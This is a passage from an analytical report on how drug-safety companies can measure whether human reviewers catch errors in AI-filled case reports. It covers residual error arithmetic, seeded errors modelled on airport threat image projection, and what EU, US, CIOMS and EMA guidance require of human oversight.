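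If the company has also kept the machine's original values, it can see what review changed. An invented sample of 1,000 coded terms might look like this:

| Machine's value | Final value | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 944 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 38 |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 10 |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong value | 2 |

The software got 50 terms wrong, so its error rate *e* is 5%. Reviewers put 38 of them right, so the detection rate *d* is 76%. They also spoiled six of the 950 right terms, so *w*, the share of right entries that they wrongly change, is about 0.6%. In total, 18 terms are still wrong:

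residual error = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *w* = 1.2% + 0.6% = 1.8%

Reviewers made 46 edits, eight of which left a wrong value in the record. Counting edits alone would have given an error rate of 4.6%, which is close to the true rate of 5% only by luck.

Wrong edits matter more as software improves. Review improves the record only if *e* × *d* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *w*. In the example with 10,000 cases, review of the old model would have helped as long as reviewers spoiled fewer than 4.2% of the right cases. With the better model, the limit is about 0.5%. At that rate, reviewers would correct 50 cases and spoil about 50, and the company would have paid for 10,000 reviews without reducing the number of flawed cases.

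False alarms can be common even among trained checkers. In 70 of the 167 errors that the pharmacy technicians recorded, the syringe was within the standard limits. A pharmacist can discard such a flag, but a case reviewer who mistakes a correct value for an error usually changes it.

Reprocessing 100 cases would take 85 hours at the 51 minutes per case implied by the GPT-4 test, not counting the time needed to settle differences between the two sets of records. Limiting the work to five important fields would cut the data entry to about six hours, plus time to read the documents. Reprocessing also misses any mistake that everyone in the department makes. If the company's coding rules wrongly classify "went yellow" as skin discolouration, the second record will contain the same code, so it is worth having an outsider process some of the sample.

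CIOMS warns of a vicious circle in which AI-generated information becomes part of the reference standard, the set of answers treated as correct, for a later model. To prevent this, a company should label the records that people produced without seeing any AI output and use only those as the reference standard.

### What the log has to keep

The table above requires both the machine's value and the final one. Saving the reviewer's first judgement is also useful. A reviewer might read the daughter's email and enter "serious", then see that the software has "non-serious" and change her answer to match. A log of only the machine's value and the final value would show no edit, as if she had agreed all along. With all three values, the company can find every case in which a reviewer switched to the software's answer and have someone else check a sample. Some of those reviewers will have been right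 to switch.

The first judgement exists only if the reviewer makes one before seeing the machine's answer. A company that shows reviewers a filled-in form from the start would need them to complete a few fields, or a random sample of cases, without seeing the machine's answers.

Researchers keep early judgements for a similar reason. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) describes software that writes reports on rare diseases. Its developers had 23 researchers and medical or biomedical experts check 632 candidate cases for a test set, with at least two people on each case. They kept the judgements from before adjudication and measured agreement on those, because people always agree after they have settled their differences, however hard the cases were.

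CIOMS sees a regulatory benefit in keeping the human decision with the AI output and its explanation. The company should also save the model version and the time of each change, or it can't tell whether detection fell after an update. Even a complete log won't show an error that the software made and everyone accepted.

### Two checkers and the errors neither found

If two people check the same cases independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what both missed. Say one checker finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second checker found 20 of the first checker's 40, so she seems to catch about half of all errors. Her 30 errors should therefore be about half of the total:

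estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 remain undetected. Because the numbers are small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to about 70, leaving between 0 and about 20 undetected.

In the syringe study, the two groups found 100 errors: 69 found by both, 17 by only the pharmacists and 14 by only the technicians. The same calculation gives a total of about 103, so perhaps three errors were missed by both groups.

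The method assumes that an error one checker misses is no harder than any other for the second checker to find. This assumption fails if both work from the same pre-populated form. Suppose the cases contain another 40 errors, such as an onset date of 25 May where the email supports 26 May, and the values look so plausible that both checkers accept them. These errors are on neither list, so the estimate stays at 60. The true total is 100, and 50 errors remain instead of the estimated 10.

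Close agreement between the checkers can even make the result look better. If both had found 28 of the same errors instead of 20, the estimated total would be about 43, with only one error missed by both. That would be reassuring if they had both read the source carefully, but it would be weak evidence of so few remaining errors if they had both noticed only the obvious mistakes on the form.

Adding more checkers doesn't remove a shared bias. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified pictures of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Shared bias affects QC less than it affects a vote if someone investigates every error that either checker reports.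 But the total number of errors estimated from the overlap between the checkers' findings will still be too low if both tend to miss the same ones.

At least one of the two checkers should therefore work from the source without seeing the form. Both also need to look for the same kinds of error. If one concentrates on dates and the other on MedDRA codes, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimated total will be far too high.

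### Planting known errors

A company can also put known mistakes, called seeded errors, into reviewers' work and count how many they catch. Suppose it plants 50 in a month and reviewers correct 35, so *d* is 70%. In the same month, they correct 140 real machine errors. If real and seeded errors are equally hard to catch, the software made about 200 errors (140 ÷ 0.7) and about 60 remain. But with only 50 seeded errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, which would leave between about 30 and 110 errors.

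The best-known use of this method is in airports. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe systems that project X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives onto images of real passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projection.

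A study at a European airport analysed almost 1.2 million tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years, in which images of prohibited items were projected into X-ray images of bags. It also included covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected items also caught more real ones, so the projected-item detection rate is a useful indicator of how well screeners detect real items. But screeners passed only 79% of the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected items. In case review, the detection rate for seeded errors is therefore more useful for comparing months than for calculating exactly how many errors remain.

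#### Choosing realistic errors

Part of the gap may come from projected items that are too easy to see. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search 600 such images. Some projected items were easier to find because they lay at a different angle from everything around them, which made them look artificial. The overall effect was small. Without these items, the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The choice of bag mattered more, as detection was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers excluded bags with simple contents.

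These findings suggest two rules for case processing. First, a seeded error has to fit the rest of the form. If the event field has "skin discolouration" but the draft narrative beside it still has "jaundice", the reviewer will notice the mismatch without opening the email. To plant an omission, the company would have to remove the fall from the narrative and the highlighting as well as from the list of events. Second, the company should plant some errors in cases with long, untidy hospital records, because planting them only in cases with short emails will overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

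The seeded errors should be ones the software actually makes, in roughly the same proportions. The log of past corrections contains only mistakes that somebody caught, so the company also needs mistakes that reviewers missed and that were found only when someone reprocessed the case. If reviewers catch 85% of seeded errors but only 70% of real ones, as measured by reprocessing, the seeded errors are too easy to spot.

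#### Keeping them out of submitted reports

Airport systems can project an item onto a real bag because the screener then looks at the bag again without it. Planting an error in a live case is riskier, because a false record goes to the regulator if the reviewer misses the error and the company fails to remove it. Even if the company restores the machine's original value, someone would have to review the field again before the deadline, because nobody has reviewed that value yet.

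Using a dummy case, made from a closed case with the names, dates and other identifying details changed, is safer. Some airport systems similarly use complete prepared images of bags, and staff can remove unrealistic ones in advance. These images work only where the screener can't see that the bag on the belt is a different one. Case reviewers have no physical object to compare with the record, so dummy cases should suit them well. The company can also include dummies without errors to measure how often reviewers change correct values. This is the equivalent of a false alarm rate, which Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate from their data.

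Reviewers should not be able to tell a dummy case from a real one, but the company's other systems must be able to identify it. The submission software needs a list of dummy case numbers to block. The duplicate finder and the search for safety signals must exclude dummy cases. The company must also block letters about them, because a reviewer may write to someone named in a dummy case, such as the patient's daughter, to ask about blood results. At the end of each day, someone can check that every dummy case that entered the queue has been removed.

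The results also need to reach someone who can use them. GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in 2016 that some airports hadn't sent their results to the national database because their software was incompatible and uploads weren't automatic. This limited the security agency's ability to use the data to improve training.

#### Scoring a team or a person

Seeded errors measure a team much faster than they measure one reviewer. In the airport data, about 100 projected items per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average screener caught fewer than 90%. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. This is adequate for a first indication. If a low score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214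 items on average. They also give the formula for predicting how reliability changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises it to about 0.82.

A reviewer who handles 15 cases a day, 3% of them with a seeded error, would see one seeded error about every two days and would need roughly 220 working days to see 100. A team of nine would see 100 in about five weeks, enough to estimate the team's detection rate to within about eight percentage points if it is near 80%. The company could get individual scores sooner by seeding more errors, but the work would then look less like ordinary cases.

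Scores also become less informative as reviewers learn the test. At the airport, detection of projected items rose over the four years, and by the end it took 189 items to reach a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or were recognising images they had seen before. They recommend replacing the easiest items when average detection approaches 90%.

#### The effect on attention

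Using seeded errors to measure reviewers' behaviour also changes that behaviour. If the better model gets 1% of cases wrong and the company adds an error to another 3%, reviewers will see errors about four times as often. This should make them more alert, since people miss rare errors more often than common ones. Airports insert images of fake threats into baggage scans partly for this reason.

Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea on a commercial platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images. The researchers mixed in images with known answers to give people feedback, and varied only the share of cancerous cells in those images, setting it at either 20% or 50%. With the 50% mix, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images, but their errors shifted towards false alarms. In case review, some false alarms would become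 wrong edits.

The measured detection rate therefore applies to a process that includes seeded errors. If a company seeds errors for a month, reports a good result and stops, reviewers may go back to missing more. A small permanent programme would avoid this, but adding dummy cases equal to 3% of the caseload would mean about 3% more reviewing.

Seeding can also make reviewers less alert. Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contained no projected item. Similarly, a reviewer who has just caught a seeded error may think the test is over and relax. Delaying the feedback until the end of the week would reduce this risk, although reviewers would learn less from it. Airports continue to run covert tests partly to keep screeners expecting real threats. A drug company's nearest equivalent would be to send an invented email to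 its own helpline, which would also test whether intake staff recognise it as a case.

### Which errors count, and how much

An error count gives a wrong height the same weight as a missed death. In the example with 10,000 cases, flawed cases fell from 100 to 50, but the 50 could do more harm than the 100. Suppose the 100 were 95 wrong codes and five serious cases labelled non-serious, and the 50 were 38 wrong codes and 12 mislabelled cases. If a wrong code causes 50 minutes of trouble and a mislabelled case causes 1,000, as in the earlier threshold example, the total rises from 9,750 minutes to 13,900.

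Weights like these are partly guesswork, so the company should also report the number of errors of each kind. Someone who thinks a mislabelled case is only five times as bad as a wrong code can then recalculate the total using their own weight. In *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) similarly argue that targets should reflect the consequences of each kind of mistake. They apply their advice to three pharmacovigilance tools, which retrieve reports about pregnancy, detect duplicates and remove people's names from text.

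It can also be unclear whether an entry is wrong, because two experienced coders may choose different but defensible MedDRA terms for the same phrase. If the answer key allows only one term, the company will count acceptable alternatives as errors. It could instead have two coders work separately from the source, then have a third sort every disagreement into clear errors and acceptable alternatives. If 60 of 1,000 finished terms differ from the first coder's choice and the third coder accepts 25 of those as alternatives, the residual error rate is 3.5%. Publishing this figure alongside the original 6% shows how much the error rate depends on judgement.

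A practical way to settle a disputed term is to ask whether a later safety search would still find the case under that term. For the daughter's email, "jaundice" and "icterus" would probably both pass this test, and "skin discolouration" would fail it.

### When the errors are rare

Accuracy is a poor measure of performance when the items to be found are rare. If 1% of reports concern a pregnancy, software that never flags one is 99% accurate. Noren and colleagues identify two common reasons why tests overstate performance: the test set contains an unrealistically large share of the rare items, and it lacks difficult ones.

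Precision, the share of the software's flags that are right, depends heavily on the mix of reports in the test set. Suppose software finds 90% of pregnancy reports and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Its precision is 98% in a test set where half the reports concern a pregnancy, but 31% in real use, where only 1% do. CIOMS describes a simple way to get a realistic figure, in which people check everything the software flags in a random sample. The result applies only to that version of the software and can't be used to estimate how many pregnancy reports it missed.

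A company can estimate how many rare and serious errors remain after review by combining two tests. For example, a company might receive 2,000 reports of deaths among 100,000 cases a year. It tests the software on a large set of known death reports and finds that 2% are mislabelled, which implies 40 a year. It then adds deliberately mislabelled deaths to the review queue, and reviewers catch 75% of them. About 10 deaths a year would remain mislabelled. If the company instead reprocessed 900 random cases, the chance of including any of these 10 would be less than one in ten.

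Both tests need difficult examples. If every death report in them contains the word "died", the estimate will leave out errors on messages such as "we lost her in June", which both the software and the reviewer are more likely to misread.

The missed cases are also worth reading one by one, and Noren and colleagues propose doing this in a structured way alongside the statistics. CIOMS gives an example from software that removes names. Leaving a full name in the text after "Mr" is a trivial failure that would damage users' trust, whereas even an expert may be unable to tell whether "AF" is someone's initials or short for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Similarly, in case review, a reviewer who overlooks "admitted to hospital" in a three-line email has probably not opened it, while one who overlooks the same words on page 31 of a hospital record may have needed more time.

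### Testing reviewers and software together

CIOMS says that when AI supports human decisions, the test should cover the people and the software as a team, not just the software's accuracy. For a system that extracts adverse events from documents, a company might also test whether people can readily spot the system's errors and whether the whole process does better than a fully manual one.

CIOMS wants such tests to account for at least the differences in people's skills and preferences. A team average can hide large differences between reviewers. Suppose five reviewers each see 100 machine errors and catch 95, 90, 85, 75 and 55 of them. The team's detection rate is 80%, but the weakest reviewer missed 45 of the 100 errors that remain. Testing only the two best reviewers would give a detection rate of 92.5%.

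CIOMS also notes that experts' answers can't serve as the standard if the aim is for people with AI to do better than experts working alone. This is a small problem for the patient's age or the date of an email, because the answer is in the source, but a serious one for causality, where experts often disagree. Seeded errors avoid the problem for factual fields because the company knows the correct answer before it inserts the error.

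CIOMS cites *Validation of a Natural Language Machine Learning Model for Safety Literature Surveillance* (Park, Djelassi and colleagues, 2023) as its example of this kind of testing. The authors, all AstraZeneca employees, tested a model that selects which published articles the safety team should read. They ran it on new articles while human teams did the same work. They used recall as the main measure because the biggest risk was missing a safety signal.

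The model's recall was comparable to that of the human teams. AstraZeneca accepted it only for products where the test demonstrated non-inferiority, meaning the results ruled out a drop in performance larger than an acceptable margin. This restriction is sensible because a good average could conceal poor results for a particular product. If the human teams didn't see the model's choices during the parallel test, the model couldn't have influenced them, as it could when people check a finished form. In that case, the overlap between the two lists could also help estimate how many relevant articles both missed.

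But Park and colleagues compared a model with people, and literature screening is a lower-risk task because few safety signals come from it. Their test doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch when the software has already filled in the fields, or whether reviewers change correct entries to incorrect ones.

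## What regulators and guidance require of human review

Neither EU nor US law sets a minimum error-detection rate for people who check AI output on safety cases. The binding pharmacovigilance rules mostly require the company to send accurate reports on time, whether a person or software filled in the fields. Guidance covers how people should oversee the AI, and a company can depart from that guidance if it meets the law in another way.

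### What the law already requires

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 520/2012 requires companies to have a quality system that ensures they submit accurate, verifiable side-effect data on time. The EU's good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) explain how to do this. According to their module on individual cases, companies should verify stored data against the original reports and monitor data entry either systematically or through regular random checks. This wording allows sampling and applies equally to data entered by a person or a language model.

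US regulations (21 CFR 314.80) give companies 15 calendar days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected. Companies must also have written procedures for receiving, evaluating and reporting side effects. These rules don't mention AI, but *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), an FDA draft guidance, states in a footnote that companies remain responsible for safety surveillance and reporting "regardless of the technology utilized".

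Under GVP, a drug company can subcontract the work to a vendor, but as the marketing authorisation holder it still has final responsibility for the quality of its pharmacovigilance system. Suppose a vendor updates its model and the new version starts labelling hospital stays as non-serious. If the vendor's reviewers accept those labels, the drug company's reports will be late, and the regulator will hold the drug company responsible.

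The company therefore needs rights to the vendor's data as well as a promise of good work. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), examines vendors' work when it inspects the drug company, and may also inspect a vendor separately. According to MHRA's *Good pharmacovigilance practice (GPvP)*, contracts should secure data, documents and support for both the company and the inspectors. For AI, it would make sense for the contract to require the vendor to give advance notice of model updates and to share the machine's original values and reviewers' changes, which the company needs to calculate the detection rate.

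The US rules may change. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA plans to propose a rule to modernise postmarketing safety reporting. The stated aims are better reports, more efficiency and closer alignment with international guidelines. Agencies often miss the dates they set for such proposals, sometimes by years.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only binding text discussed here that names automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary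 competence, training, authority and support.

On a case form, Article 14 of the EU AI Act would mean that a reviewer could change "non-serious" to "serious" and knew that people tend to accept such labels too easily. A provider might argue that a warning and a training course satisfy the awareness requirement, although these measures help only somewhat. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also normally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no similar requirement for other high-risk systems.

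Article 14 probably doesn't apply to ordinary case processing. An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be part of a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs outside assessment, or its use can be on a list in the Act that includes recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Software that fills in a safety report for a regulator doesn't normally diagnose or treat the patient, and the list doesn't mention pharmacovigilance. *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, says that most AI used in the life of a medicine will fall outside the high-risk requirements.

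CIOMS is more cautious and advises assessing each system case by case, with legal advice where appropriate, because a small change in use can matter. For example, a chatbot that takes a patient's report might count as a medical device if it then recommends treatment. The high-risk list also covers AI that evaluates workers or assigns tasks according to their individual behaviour. The software that fills in a company's cases could therefore fall outside the high-risk category, while an AI system that scores its reviewers and decides which cases each one gets falls within it.

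An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 also postponed the high-risk duties, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. So even a company whose system is high-risk doesn't yet have to comply with Article 14.

### What CIOMS recommends

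The CIOMS report of December 2025 deals with pharmacovigilance much more directly, but CIOMS isn't a regulator and its report has no legal force. Its basic position is that some human oversight is always required. If a company has nobody in the loop or on the loop in a pharmacovigilance process, it should justify this with a risk assessment and take measures to reduce the risk.

These two statements seem to conflict, since the second allows a process without the oversight that the first requires. The best way to reconcile them is probably through the human in command. A company might let software link duplicate reports with nobody checking the links or monitoring the system from day to day, but a manager would still have decided to allow this and could stop it. This is very limited oversight, and the company has to explain in its risk assessment why it is enough.

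CIOMS bases the amount of oversight on the harm an unnoticed mistake could do. The risk assessment should consider:

- the technology, including how new it is and whether it keeps learning in use;
- the context, with more caution for new substances, clinical trial cases and public health emergencies;
- how much the software's output counts in the decision compared with other information;
- how likely a failure is, how easily people would detect it and what damage it would do.

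For the daughter's email, missing a duplicate would usually do little harm to patients. Wrongly labeling the case non-serious could delay an urgent report, and the mistake is hard to detect because the case then looks like thousands of others. Seriousness labeling therefore needs closer review than duplicate detection, even if the software makes the same share of mistakes on both.

CIOMS asks for particular care with generative AI because the answers can vary between runs, outsiders often can't see the training data, and false answers can look coherent and convincing. That last problem is a reason to check the output, but it also means a quick check may miss false answers.

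The company should keep the risk assessment on file with its test plan and results, its plan for human oversight, its criteria for increasing or reducing quality control, and a schedule for reviewing all of this. It also needs a plan for continuing the work if the AI fails. Once automation has reduced the number of reviewers, that plan should name the people who would take over.

CIOMS also wants companies to apply quality assurance to human oversight. When people monitor generative AI, their processes should be "demonstrated to be effective" and remain dependable when the output is wrong. This comes close to asking companies to measure how often reviewers catch errors, but CIOMS doesn't specify which measurement would be enough. One company might test reviewers with planted errors, while another might count how many staff completed a course.

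### Model influence and decision consequence

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 sets out a more formal, seven-step way to judge risk. The company defines the question it wants to answer, defines the AI's role in answering it and assesses the risk. It then plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

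The risk depends on two factors. Model influence is how much the AI's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the answer were wrong. In the first of the FDA's two hypothetical examples, an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Both influence and consequence are high, so the risk is high.

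In the second, AI checks whether vials contain the right volume of medicine. A mistake would matter a great deal, but the manufacturer also measures a representative sample from each batch before release. The FDA rates the model's influence as low because of this sample, and the overall risk as medium.

The same reasoning applies to the seriousness of the daughter's case. The model's influence is high if it decides alone and low if a reviewer decides from the email before seeing the model's answer. Its influence is harder to rate in the usual design, in which the reviewer approves a label already on the screen. A person formally makes the decision, but if the model wrongly labels 100 serious cases as non-serious and reviewers accept 80 of those labels, the model has in effect decided those 80 cases. A company can't know the model's influence without knowing how often reviewers correct its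 mistakes.

#### Does the draft cover case processing?

The FDA counts at least some uses of AI in drug safety case processing as supporting regulatory decisions. One example it lists is "identifying, evaluating, and processing for reporting" information about side effects. It excludes AI used only for efficiency, such as managing internal workflows or drafting a submission, provided this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

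Software that extracts events or classifies their seriousness is therefore in scope. A tool that distributes cases evenly among reviewers probably isn't, but one that selects which cases skip human review probably is, even if the company calls it workflow software. Narrative drafting is less clear, because writing is on the list of exclusions but a narrative that omits the mother's fall could affect a safety assessment.

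The FDA encourages companies that are unsure to contact it early, but its Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program, which exists to discuss AI in pharmacovigilance, doesn't give advice on compliance with pharmacovigilance rules. The FDA acknowledges that companies don't normally submit their pharmacovigilance procedures. They may complete all seven steps by themselves and keep the documents for an inspection.

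#### Still a draft

*Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a web page listing FDA's work in this area, still described the agency's guidance as a draft at the end of June 2026, as did a US government database in late July. No final version seems to have appeared since. Even a final version would only make recommendations, because "should" in FDA guidance means that something is suggested but not required.

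It is hard to predict when the FDA will finalise its existing draft guidance. FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) lists only the new and revised drafts that the drug centre plans, so it does not show whether an existing draft will be finalised. Its only AI item concerns manufacturing. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* describes additions in July 2026, but the new AI item concerns software used in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

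Several leaders of the FDA's AI work have also left. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have departed, although the acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. Under a presidential order, the FDA (2026) now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which affects searches for newer documents.

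### Two papers from the European Medicines Agency

In its *Reflection paper on the use of artificial intelligence*, which dates from September 2024 and covers the whole life of a medicine, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) distinguishes "high patient risk", where AI affects patients' safety, from "high regulatory impact", where AI substantially affects a regulator's decision. A wrong seriousness label could involve both if it delays a report that would have led to a warning.

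In pharmacovigilance, the EMA accepts that AI models for classifying reports may continue to learn while in use, a practice it discourages in some clinical trials. The marketing authorisation holder must validate the model, monitor and document its performance, and include the model in the pharmacovigilance system.

In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA jointly issued ten short principles for AI in drug development, which also cover AI used after a medicine goes on sale. Two apply directly to human review: oversight should be proportionate to the risk, and performance tests should cover "the complete system including human-AI interactions" (EMA, *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*, 2026). Bleifer (2026), in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, notes that the principles aren't formal industry guidance but signal what may follow. The principles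 contain no sample sizes, pass marks or examples from case processing.

### Proof that reviewers catch errors

Guidance is moving towards testing people and software together. In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA recommends that when a system has a human in the loop, the company evaluate "the performance of the human-AI team". It also recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates. Under this advice, it would not be enough for a company to report the model's accuracy and state that somebody checks the output.

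But a team can pass such a test even if its reviewers catch few errors. Suppose a model gets 2% of fields wrong, reviewers catch a quarter of those errors, and the company's limit is 2%. The team passes with a residual error of 1.5%, but the model would have passed without the reviewers. If an update later raises the model's error rate to 8%, the same reviewers will leave 6% of fields wrong. If the company had measured the reviewers' detection rate, it would have known before the update that they offered little protection.

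| Source | Legal status | What it asks of human review | Proof that reviewers catch errors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU and US reporting rules | Binding | No specific check of AI output, but the company answers for the report | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, for high-risk systems only and not yet in application | People can oversee the system effectively and know about automation bias | No explicit test |
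| CIOMS | Expert guidance | Oversight in proportion to risk, with quality assurance of that oversight | Some, but no set measure |
| FDA draft of January 2025 | Non-binding draft | Evaluation of the human-AI team | Of the team's performance, not of the detection rate |
| EMA reflection paper | Non-binding | The company monitors and documents the model's performance | No |
| EMA–FDA principles | Non-binding | Assessment of the complete system, including human-AI interactions | In general terms only |

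The binding rules don't remove the need for proof that reviewers catch errors, because a company whose reviewers miss errors will get into trouble for late or inaccurate reports only if somebody notices them. Suppose a company receives 3,000 serious cases a year. The software labels 60 of them non-serious, and reviewers correct half of those. The other 30 go into the 90-day queue. If the company sends the remaining 2,970 on time, its records will show perfect compliance for serious cases.

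An inspector who reread the source documents for 100 randomly chosen cases labelled non-serious would have only about a 35% chance of finding any of the 30. A company would learn far more by planting known errors or testing its software on known serious cases, but none of the binding rules specifically requires either.

### What inspectors have said

There is very little public evidence of how inspectors treat AI in case processing. MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance unravelled* (2024), a report on a symposium the regulator held, acknowledged that as of April 2024 MHRA inspectors had not yet inspected an AI system in pharmacovigilance. This may well have changed since.

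The programme for *European Drug Safety & AI 2026*, a conference held in Barcelona in February 2026, suggests that inspectors have examined companies' use of AI. It advertised a session with evidence from 2025 inspections by the EMA and the Austrian agency AGES about scrutiny of AI in case workflows, chatbots and literature searches. However, this is a speaker's advertisement for a talk, and it describes no actual inspection finding. There seems to be no published case in which a regulator criticised a company because its reviewers had accepted too many machine errors.

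Companies therefore have to prepare without knowing what inspectors will accept. The documents CIOMS lists are a sensible start. An inspector could also reasonably ask to see a case the software got wrong, and ask who approved it, how long that person had it open and what the company did next. A signed procedure requiring human review wouldn't contain that information.

### Full review or review in proportion to risk

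A regulator could require a person to review every case. Inspectors could easily check compliance, and the rule wouldn't depend on a risk assessment written by a company that wants to save money. It would also protect against rare, serious errors that a sample is likely to miss. The rule is especially attractive while most companies haven't measured their detection rates, because a company that doesn't know how many errors its reviewers catch can't know how many more it will miss if they review fewer cases.

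A rule that requires human review of every case can ensure that a reviewer clicks to approve each one, but not that they read it carefully. It could also spread reviewers' time too thinly. Suppose a company has 250 hours of reviewers' time for 1,000 cases, which contain 100 machine errors, 60 of them in the 200 riskiest cases. A full check takes 30 minutes per case and catches 80% of the errors, while a 15-minute check catches 40%. Giving every case a 15-minute check would use all 250 hours and catch 40 errors. Fully checking only the 200 riskiest cases would take 100 hours and catch 48.

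| How reviewers spend the 250 hours | Errors left in the 200 riskiest cases | Errors left in all 1,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes on every case | 36 | 60 |
| 30 minutes on each of the 200 riskiest and on 300 others at random | 12 | 40 |

Proportionate review does better here because the company has correctly identified the risky cases. If its risk rating were no better than chance, both plans would leave 60 errors. If the regulator also made the company provide the 500 hours needed to check every case fully, only 20 errors would remain. The choice is therefore partly about money, and a company that calls its review proportionate may just be unwilling to pay for more.

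CIOMS, the FDA and the EMA all favour proportionate review, and on balance this seems right. A reviewer who spends thirty minutes confirming a patient's height and other minor details would do more good spending that time on a 40-page hospital record. But the guidance leaves companies too free to decide how much evidence they need before reducing review. A better rule would require full review by default for anything that affects the deadline or the medical assessment, and let a company reduce it only after measuring both the software's error rate and the share of errors its reviewers catch. The company would have to repeat both measurements after a major model update, and return to full review if either result was worse than a limit agreed with the regulator.
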